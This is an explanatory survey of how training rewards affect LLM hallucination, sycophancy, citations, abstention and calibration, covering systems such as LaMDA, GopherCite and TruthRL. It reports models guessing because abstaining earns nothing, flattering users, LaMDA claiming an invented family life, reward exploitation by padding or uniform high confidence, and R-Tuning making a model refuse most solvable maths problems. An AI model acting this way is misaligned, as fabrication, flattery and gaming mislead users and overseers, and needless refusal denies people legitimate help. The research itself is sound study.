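Invented references are among the problems that have largely disappeared. In 2023, 55% of the references in short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake. Given the same requests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Turner (2026) describes the rate for leading models as at or approaching zero in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study. Models still make things up about niche subjects and invent software packages, but less often than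 before.

Models with low error rates in tests can still make many errors in use. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Many of the researchers who wrote those papers probably used older or cheaper models than the best available now. But even an error rate of 0.1% would produce 100,000 fakes if people asked models for 100 million references.

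Queen and Zou found that models have largely stopped one form of sycophancy, abandoning correct answers when challenged, which Yao and colleagues had found in smaller and older models. But models have become more likely to praise whatever the user seems to prefer. This could happen if developers train against errors they can check, such as changing a correct answer, but still reward replies that users like. Queen and Zou tracked behaviour rather than training, so their study can't confirm this.

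Persistent users can still get some models to accept falsehoods. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which users repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The highest rate was about 150 times the lowest, so no single rate describes current AI systems.

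Few published figures cover confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4, so readers could see that accuracy and calibration had moved in opposite directions. The newer reports show whether accuracy improved, but not whether the models' remaining wrong answers were given with more confidence.

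## Asking for sources as a learning target

A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to judge whether a given page supports it. In 2021 and 2022, several developers used this easier judgment in training. Some had people look up a model's claims and correct them. Others had the model find its own evidence and showed that evidence to the raters.

### Three measures of support

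Thoppilan and colleagues measured LaMDA's use of sources in three ways. Groundedness is the number of supported replies divided by the number of replies that make claims about the world. Informativeness is the number of supported replies divided by the number of all replies. Citation accuracy is the number of replies that give the web address of a source divided by the number that make explicit claims about the world, excluding well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs.

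Suppose LaMDA gives 100 replies. Forty make claims about the world, and sources support 30 of those. Groundedness is 75% (30 of 40), and informativeness is 30% (30 of 100). Citation accuracy leaves out replies that state well-known facts. If five of the 40 do so and 21 of the other 35 include a link, citation accuracy is 60%. A reply such as "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness, because it makes no claim about the world.

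Despite its name, citation accuracy measures only whether a response includes a link. In one published conversation, a user asked LaMDA how many apples would remain if someone with 184,624 gave away 18,371. LaMDA answered "You have 6 apples left" and linked to a page on a homework website. The right answer is 166,253, but if the definition is read literally, the link would still count in LaMDA's favour.

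Groundedness is also different from truth. If dozens of websites repeat the directory's misprint of the organist's birthday, "3 March" is grounded but false. The true date, 14 October, is ungrounded if it appears only in a parish register that nobody has put online. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy. Its advantage is that users can look at the source and decide whether to trust it.

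In practice, the crowd workers who measured groundedness were judging something closer to truth. They had to mark a reply as incorrect if anything in it was not the general consensus in their search results. This catches most invented claims, because no page repeats them, but misses myths that most pages repeat.

### Learning to look things up

LaMDA ranked finished replies by quality to choose between them. A second stage of training taught it to check and rewrite a draft. Crowd workers held 4,000 conversations with LaMDA, steering them towards factual subjects, and decided whether each of its statements needed a source. If one did, they looked it up and rewrote the reply to fit what they found, adding a link if they had used a web page. They worked with the same search system, calculator and translator that the model would later use.

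LaMDA learned to imitate the searches and the rewriting. In the first task, it reads the conversation and its own draft, then writes a query such as "Rafael Nadal's age". In the second, it uses the result to revise the draft. If the draft gives Nadal's age as 31 and the search result gives 35, the model should change the number. It can also send another query, up to a fixed limit.

In this stage, the model learns mainly from human text rather than human ratings. Schulman argued that imitating better-informed writers teaches a model to guess. This design should avoid much of that problem because the worker's extra knowledge comes from a search result that is also given to the model. The model can learn to copy "35" from the result instead of guessing a number.

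In an example from Thoppilan and colleagues, one of them asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft reply praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This sounds plausible, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched twice for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got two extracts from an Australian gallery's website, neither of which mentioned Miró. The final reply replaced the claim with a detail from the second extract, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

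LaMDA removed the claim about Miró because it had found no support for it. It hadn't shown that the claim was false, and it might have removed a true one for the same reason. The new reply was still specific and probably still interesting. Search therefore gives a model without the relevant knowledge an alternative to inventing an answer or saying "I don't know".

After this stage, LaMDA's citation accuracy was 65%. Its groundedness had risen by about five points to 73.2%, but the model now made claims in about 85% of its replies instead of 74%, so the share of all replies with unsupported claims hardly changed, falling from about 24% to 23%. The training mostly added supported claims rather than removing unsupported ones. LaMDA gave supported information more often than crowd workers without search tools, but far less often than workers with them.

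The researchers also had LaMDA play Mount Everest and teach facts about the mountain, using only the greeting "Hi, I'm Mount Everest" to set up the role. Crowd workers found 65% of its replies helpful, a rating that required the information to be correct, compared with 18% for the pretrained model. However, about 30% of LaMDA's replies contained facts that could not be attributed to known sources. The test was small, with 600 turns divided among four versions of the model.

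### Invented lives

When LaMDA speaks as a mountain, nobody is misled, because its greeting makes the role clear. But chatbots also claim to have human lives without saying that they are playing a role. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* lists ten candidate replies that Meena produced to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" In one, the speaker moved to Hawaii a year ago and is studying marine biology. In others, the speaker lives in California, was born in the desert or comes from the Pacific Northwest. No search could confirm or refute these stories, so a rater can know that they are false only by knowing that the speaker is a program.

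LaMDA's guidelines exempted claims about the speaker from checking. Thoppilan and colleagues reasoned that the model could speak for an improvised persona, so "I baked three cakes last week" needed no source, while a claim about Julius Caesar's birth did. If a statement was only about the persona, the crowd workers collecting training data marked it "good" without checking it. The workers measuring groundedness didn't count claims about the speaker as factual claims.

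The exemption is reasonable for role play, but it means that claims about an invented life can't lower a model's groundedness score. Such claims can even appear beside a real source. When a user asked how long pickling takes, LaMDA replied that it usually fermented its own for a couple of hours when planning to use them the next day, and linked to a recipe.

The exemption also covers anyone the public wouldn't recognise, so an invented birthday for an obscure church organist may well not count as a factual claim.

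The best-known examples of LaMDA's personal claims come from *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), a conversation that Google engineer Blake Lemoine published to convince people that the model was a person. Google suspended him after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient (Chang, 2022, *What a Google AI chatbot said that convinced an engineer*). LaMDA's replies include claims that it enjoys spending time with friends and family, meditates every day and sometimes goes for days without talking to anyone. Lemoine edited some of his questions for publication but none of the replies.

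Lemoine himself told LaMDA that it often described things it had not done, such as being in a classroom, and asked whether it realised that it was making up stories. LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathise. Whether or not it had feelings, its talk of spending time with family was false, because a program has no family.

The exemption can explain why groundedness training would not remove these claims, since a crowd worker who followed the guidelines would have marked the one about daily meditation as "good". It doesn't explain where the claims came from. Meena made similar ones without any such training, after learning from conversations in which people described their real lives. LaMDA's pretraining data also included more than a billion public dialogues. Lemoine's questions probably contributed too. Near the start of their conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people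 at Google to know it was sentient.

Even the link with the exemption is an inference, because Lemoine doesn't describe how Google trained the version he used. The exemption also doesn't help settle whether LaMDA had feelings, since no crowd worker could have answered that question with a search tool.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model. They wrote 23 rules for it, including that it must not claim to have feelings or pretend to have a human identity. Crowd workers tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, then judged whether it had. A separate reward model learned to predict these judgments, and training penalized Sparrow for predicted violations. Across all the rules, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations.

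Some of the rules covered false statements that raters might not otherwise penalize, such as claims to have a body. With these rules, raters didn't have to decide for themselves whether such claims mattered, as they would if asked only about general quality. But a rule against claiming feelings controls what the model states, regardless of what it represents internally. For this reason, Glaese and colleagues described their aim as correctness rather than honesty.

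### Supported but false

Sparrow was also one of several systems that showed raters evidence for each answer. The first was OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages and save quotations. According to the *WebGPT* paper, raters compared pairs of answers along with these quotations. They rated how trustworthy each source was and how well the sources supported each claim. They didn't have to do their own research, which OpenAI considered too difficult and subjective.

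Raters had much better conditions than in most rating work. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters didn't lose money by checking carefully. The instructions listed unsupported information first among the things to consider. However, the reward model learned only from the final judgment of which answer was better. The researchers also tried training it to predict some of the detailed judgments, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

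On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, both higher than GPT-3's results. The researchers credit WebGPT's tendency to use reliable sources, which came partly from the search engine and partly from their instructions. WebGPT still sometimes relied on very poor sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

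DeepMind's GopherCite had to support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters two questions:

- Is the answer plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

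Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. The reward model learned to predict their preferences and whether they would find an answer supported and plausible.

This worked well on ordinary questions. On a set of factual questions, raters found 50% of the model's first answers plausible and supported, and 80% when the reward model chose the best of 64. On questions that needed a longer explanation, a version also trained with reinforcement learning reached 67%. The reward model's scores also helped identify answers with weak evidence. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of factual questions with the lowest scores, raters approved of more than 90% of the remaining answers.

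The result on TruthfulQA was very different. Menick and colleagues had people judge the same GopherCite answers twice, once with the quotations and once against a list of correct and incorrect answers. The table compares these answers with those from Gopher, the model on which GopherCite is based. All figures are percentages.

| | Gopher | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | not measured | 59.3 |
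| Truthful | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| Informative | 82.2 | 96.9 |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2 | 22.2 |

Raters judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% were truthful. At least 36.9% were therefore supported and plausible but not truthful, which is more than three-fifths of the answers that raters approved.

GopherCite was also less truthful than Gopher, the model it came from. About 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, such as declining to comment, while GopherCite gave almost none. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed. The researchers had trained GopherCite always to answer directly, which probably explains the drop in truthfulness better than its use of quotations does.

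When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. In another example, it answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't literally true but still considered them supported.

A deeper problem, according to Menick and colleagues, is that few people publish pages explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that must quote something has no evidence for the true answer. Where people have debunked a myth, such as the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite could quote them. Requiring sources therefore favours claims that people write down, and many true statements, especially negative ones, are too obvious or too obscure for anyone to write down.

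TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen to mislead, so the gap should be smaller in ordinary use. WebGPT's higher score also shows that a system trained to give sources can do much better on the test. WebGPT's raters assessed the reliability of sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages the search engine returned. But the two systems had different base models and answered in different ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of source quality.

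Sparrow used a similar method in conversation. When it gave evidence, raters found its answers supported and plausible 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues note that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to judge whether a statement faithfully reflected its source.

Even a rater who can judge perfectly whether evidence supports a claim can be misled if the evidence is one-sided. The WebGPT paper acknowledges that its training rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence. WebGPT and Menick et al. both suggest debate as a remedy, in which a model also looks for evidence against the claim.

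### Citations that people don't check

These systems depended on raters who read the evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people are free to ignore it. On a public website, users asked a question, saw replies from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. They added features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry model, which gave each feature a weight for how strongly it was associated with winning.

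Replies with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim and citations that were irrelevant to it had similar effects on winning, with weights of 0.29 and 0.27. Other things being equal, a reply one unit ahead on the study's scale in either kind would win about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

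These are correlations, and voters also preferred longer replies, which have room for more citations of every kind. Nor were the voters paid raters who had been told to check whether citations supported the claims. Still, a reward model trained on such votes would probably score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a good one. Adding links would then raise a dialogue model's reward whether or not they supported its claims.

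Search can make replies more appealing even without visible citations. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in a general chat setting and hid the links. Voters had no clear overall preference, but they preferred the version with search when they wanted to look up a fact. The researchers note that this version typically gave precise dates, names and statistics. An invented answer can include such details too, so the preference doesn't prove that voters recognised the more accurate reply.

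### Search-based assistants in 2026

Modern assistants search far more extensively than LaMDA did, but their citations still contain errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by leading systems were fabricated. Newer models may do better, since Queen and Zou found that some rarely invent references.

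A cited page may exist and still not support the claim. The same paper cites a 2025 benchmark, DRBench, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark based on requests from users of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so DRACO's lower figures don't mean that citations have become worse. DRACO's 65% also isn't comparable with LaMDA's figure, which measured only whether a link was present.

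Readers also see only a small part of what an assistant finds. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the search results it retrieved, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. A low rate may mean that the assistant left out irrelevant pages, or that it left out pages that disagreed with its answer. A reader who checks only the cited pages can't tell which.

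AI judges can check many more citations than people can, but their instructions determine what they check. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes two sets of instructions. One has the judge look for factual claims that lack a citation. The other has it decide whether a cited extract is relevant, and an extract passes even if it supports only some of the claim's key points. Neither has the judge check whether the source is right. An answer that gave the organist's birthday as 3 March and cited the misprinted directory would pass both checks.

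## Rewarding correct answers and admissions of ignorance

Checking answers against an answer key can catch errors that checking citations misses, such as a false birthday supported by a misprinted directory. Training against answer keys makes models more accurate, but it doesn't by itself stop them from confabulating. A wrong answer and "I don't know" usually get the same score, so a model with no information loses no points by making something up.

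### Why guessing never loses

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by admitting ignorance. Even guessing a random date for someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under the grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

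In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini ranks above the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy despite making nearly three times as many errors. According to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations*, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%.

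Test scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose. Many developers also use the same 1-or-0 score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

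This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error must be 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance it averages −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. Giving *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentives.

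With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores −51. Without the penalty, o4-mini scores higher. Under the penalty, a model that declined every question would score higher than either.

Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and told students about them. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the penalty in each question. They tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the safeguard's effect when the question didn't mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, and all figures are percentages.

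| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. With one point off for each error, the safeguard improved every model's score. Stating that penalty in the question also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models remained overconfident. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

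### The rating scale in the same terms

Meena's two questions give a sensible "I don't know" half a point, whereas an accuracy score gives it nothing. A specific answer earns 1 if raters accept it and 0 if they reject it. These are the scores for a threshold of 50%, except that they depend on the raters' acceptance instead of correctness. Specificity alone gives "I don't know" no points, as GenericBot showed.

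Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the organist's true birthday, and hurried raters accept every correct date and 80% of wrong ones. The raters then accept 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of its answers.

| Scoring | Average for giving a date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, no penalty | 0.10 | 0 |
| Answer key, errors cost 3 | −2.60 | 0 |
| Specificity alone, hurried raters | 0.82 | 0 |
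| Sensibleness and specificity, hurried raters | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Sensibleness and specificity, raters who catch every error | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Under the plain answer key, a guess scores higher on average than abstaining, because abstaining scores nothing. Hurried raters also score a guess higher, by a much wider margin, because they miss most wrong dates.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a plain correctness reward affects how often models abstain. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an error or a refusal earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

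The test questions had no answer. Some were factual, such as where all aliens are located, and others were mathematics problems that lacked essential information. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to work out the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original problem, the numbers begin with 1. The test version left this out, so many answers were possible, but a model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

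Training cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, the models refused at most 2% of the questions in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set. All the training problems had answers, so refusing never earned a point.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for refusing to answer them. Three of the models refused 70–99% of the unanswerable test questions, including factual ones, although this training used only mathematics problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still refused hardly any of the unanswerable mathematics problems. On answerable problems, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points, but it fell by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

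Those answerable problems all came from mathematics and physics, so the results don't show whether a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also refuse many ordinary ones.

### A separate reward for abstaining

A model can also fail to know the answer to an answerable question. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and compared this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining.

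The training method has the model write a group of replies to each question, then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a group consists of one error and one abstention, the two-way reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the group's average, so training makes abstaining more likely. In a group with more correct answers than errors, the average is above 0, so the same reward makes abstaining less likely.

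The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied documents that might contain the answers. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. After training with the two-way reward, it answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, whereas the one trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

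They also tested RLHF-trained versions of two models. Averaged over four sets of questions, RLHF changed the share of wrong answers by less than five percentage points in either direction. The three-way reward cut that share by more than 30 points.

Wei and colleagues report that a neutral reward for abstaining works best, but this result depends on how answers are scored. If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct and *a* is the reward for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than *a*, so *p* must exceed (1 + *a*)/2. The three abstention rewards they tried therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

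| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The researchers used a score that subtracts 1 point for an error and gives 0 for an abstention, as the neutral reward does. The positive reward performs best if an error loses 3 points instead, and the negative reward performs best if only accuracy counts. The experiment is good evidence that developers can adjust how often a model abstains, but it can't show how often a model should abstain.

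### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best guess and state how likely it is to be right. The **Brier score** measures how well that stated confidence matches the outcome:

Brier score = (*q* − *a*)²

Here *q* is the stated confidence, and *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted it from the usual point for correctness in a method they call RLCR:

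reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Suppose "3 March" has a 30% chance of being the organist's birthday.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

For any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating the true probability *p* that the answer is correct. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The point for correctness is essential because, if only the Brier score counted, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

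The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, sometimes leaving out one or both paragraphs. With the correctness reward alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier score added to the reward, these figures were 62.1% and 0.03. Asking the first model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

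On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier score. An error of 0.21 is still too large for users to rely on a figure such as "80% confident" when they ask the model questions unlike those it was trained on.

Stated confidence is more practical than abstention because developers don't have to fix a threshold for answering during training. A medical service could hide answers below 90% confidence, while a pub quiz app could show everything. Stated confidence may also be better calibrated than the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that this is true of models trained with RLHF.

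### Long answers

A biography may contain twenty claims, some certain and some doubtful, so a single confidence figure is a poor guide to any one of them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model list its claims and give a confidence for each. They found that adding a Brier score to the reward still gave a weak and brittle training signal. Two attempts at the same biography make different claims, so the difference between their rewards mostly reflects their content, not how well calibrated they are. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the model could raise its reward most easily by giving every claim high confidence.

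They therefore trained the two separately. For calibration, they used direct preference optimization on pairs of replies with the same claims but different confidence figures, where the preferred reply was less confident about false claims and more confident about true ones. For accuracy, they used this reward:

reward = number of correct claims − 0.6 × number of claims

A correct claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be correct. A biography with ten claims scores 2 if eight are correct and −1 if five are.

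A model can exploit this reward by listing true statements that have nothing to do with the question. To prevent this, the researchers used automatic relevance checks and gave −1 to any reply that failed.

In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. A 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, which rewards precision, detail and relevance together, reached 47.1%. On a separate test, the new method remained competitive with the original model in its coverage of relevant facts, so it didn't become more accurate simply by writing less. Calibration improved on one set of requests, where the expected calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136, but worsened on biographies, where it rose from 0.124 to 0.189.

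### Adapting the reward to the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model could have answered. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead based the reward on the model's other attempts at the question. They started by assuming that every level of accuracy was equally likely, then updated this using the number of correct and wrong answers. The reward for abstaining is *Q* − 0.5, where *Q* is the resulting probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. After four wrong answers and no correct ones, *Q* is 97% and the reward is 0.47, while after four correct answers and no wrong ones, the reward is −0.47.

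An answer scores 1 if it is correct or −1 if it is wrong, minus half its Brier score. The Brier score uses the average probability of the answer's words as the confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore scores −1.41, and one given with 30% confidence scores −1.05.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions. Every version had the same five Wikipedia passages. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

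| Reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructed to abstain if unsure | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | −9.1 |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 14.3 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 | 14.4 |

CalibraRL scores 87.9% on the measure that Zhang and colleagues call truthfulness, clearly above TruthRL's 80.6%. But this measure counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would score 100%. CalibraRL's rates of correct and wrong answers were each about seven points lower than TruthRL's. This is an improvement only if the harm of a wrong answer outweighs the benefit of a correct one.

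The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing. On average across three sets of questions, CalibraRL gave slightly more correct answers than TruthRL (40.0% against 38.3%) and fewer wrong ones (19.2% against 22.9%).

### What abstention costs

Models can also learn to abstain too often. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answer "I don't know" on questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the share it got right fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The version trained with three-way rewards got 84.6% right, so the damage came from R-Tuning's way of teaching abstention and is avoidable.

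No single penalty for a wrong answer is right for every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing a lift's maximum load. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer next and a wrong answer worst. Stating the penalty in the question solves the problem for tests, but users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

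Scoring every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention also leaves no place for useful partial answers. "Sometime in autumn" is true and could be enough for the person asking, but a grader whose answer key contains only "14 October" would probably mark it wrong.

Users may not welcome more caution either. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to texts that sounded more assertive. A developer whose assistant often says "I don't know" may lose users to one that guesses, particularly if users seldom find out which guesses were wrong. The training experiments measure benchmark performance, so they give little indication of whether people would accept a model that declines 61% of their questions.

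### When the checker is wrong

All these rewards depend on a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For factual questions, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Other researchers use language models as judges, but these can accept wrong answers that are stated confidently. When Wei and colleagues had three models judge the same replies, the estimated error rate ranged only from 18.2% to 20.2%. This agreement is reassuring, but judges trained on similar text could share the same misconceptions.

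If a checker accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and all correct ones, a penalty designed for a threshold of *t* makes answering worthwhile whenever

*p* > (*t* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

With a threshold of 75% and a checker that misses 20% of errors, a model gains by answering whenever its confidence is above 69%, slightly below the intended threshold. But if the share of errors missed (*f*) is at least as large as the threshold (*t*), the cutoff falls to zero or below, and even a guess that is almost certainly wrong raises the expected reward. Hurried raters who accept 80% of invented dates would therefore completely cancel the deterrent effect of a penalty of 3.

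Many requests have no answer key. Liu and Wang automatically checked claims against search evidence, which extends factual rewards to biographies and explanations. This check tests whether the evidence supports a claim, which doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Advice, jokes and condolences contain few claims to check, so a model trained only on checkable facts would learn little about writing them well.

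### What human raters could do

People still have to decide how heavily to penalize an error, since this depends on who will use the answer and for what. They also have to check the problems that models generate. When Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable, they considered crowd workers unable to review the results reliably, so two of the researchers checked a sample. They judged about 87% of the sampled problems correct. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52, so even experts found it hard to say when a question has no answer.

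For open-ended conversation, developers will probably keep using human ratings in some form, and they could instruct raters to give credit for a warranted "I don't know". But a rater can't tell from the reply whether the model lacked the answer. A developer can find out by asking the model the same question many times and showing the rater how often it was right. Without an answer key, the developer can check whether the attempts disagree, but this is a weaker clue because trained models often repeat the same error.

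For the organist's birthday, the instructions might look like this:

- Give full credit to a date that you have confirmed in a reliable source.
- Give substantial credit to "I don't know" if the model usually gets this question wrong, and little if it usually gets it right.
- Give a date that you cannot confirm less credit than a warranted "I don't know".
- Count an admission as specific if it says what is missing or where to look, as in "I don't know his birthday, but the parish register may record it."

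This scheme is rough and untested, and its third rule would penalize some obscure truths. It would work only if raters had time to look up answers. In the example where the model has a 10% chance of being right, raters who accept 80% of wrong dates would have to give "I don't know" more than 0.82 points for guessing to score lower on average. If they looked dates up and accepted only 30% of the wrong ones, anything above 0.37 would be enough, and "I don't know" already earned half a point on Meena's scale.
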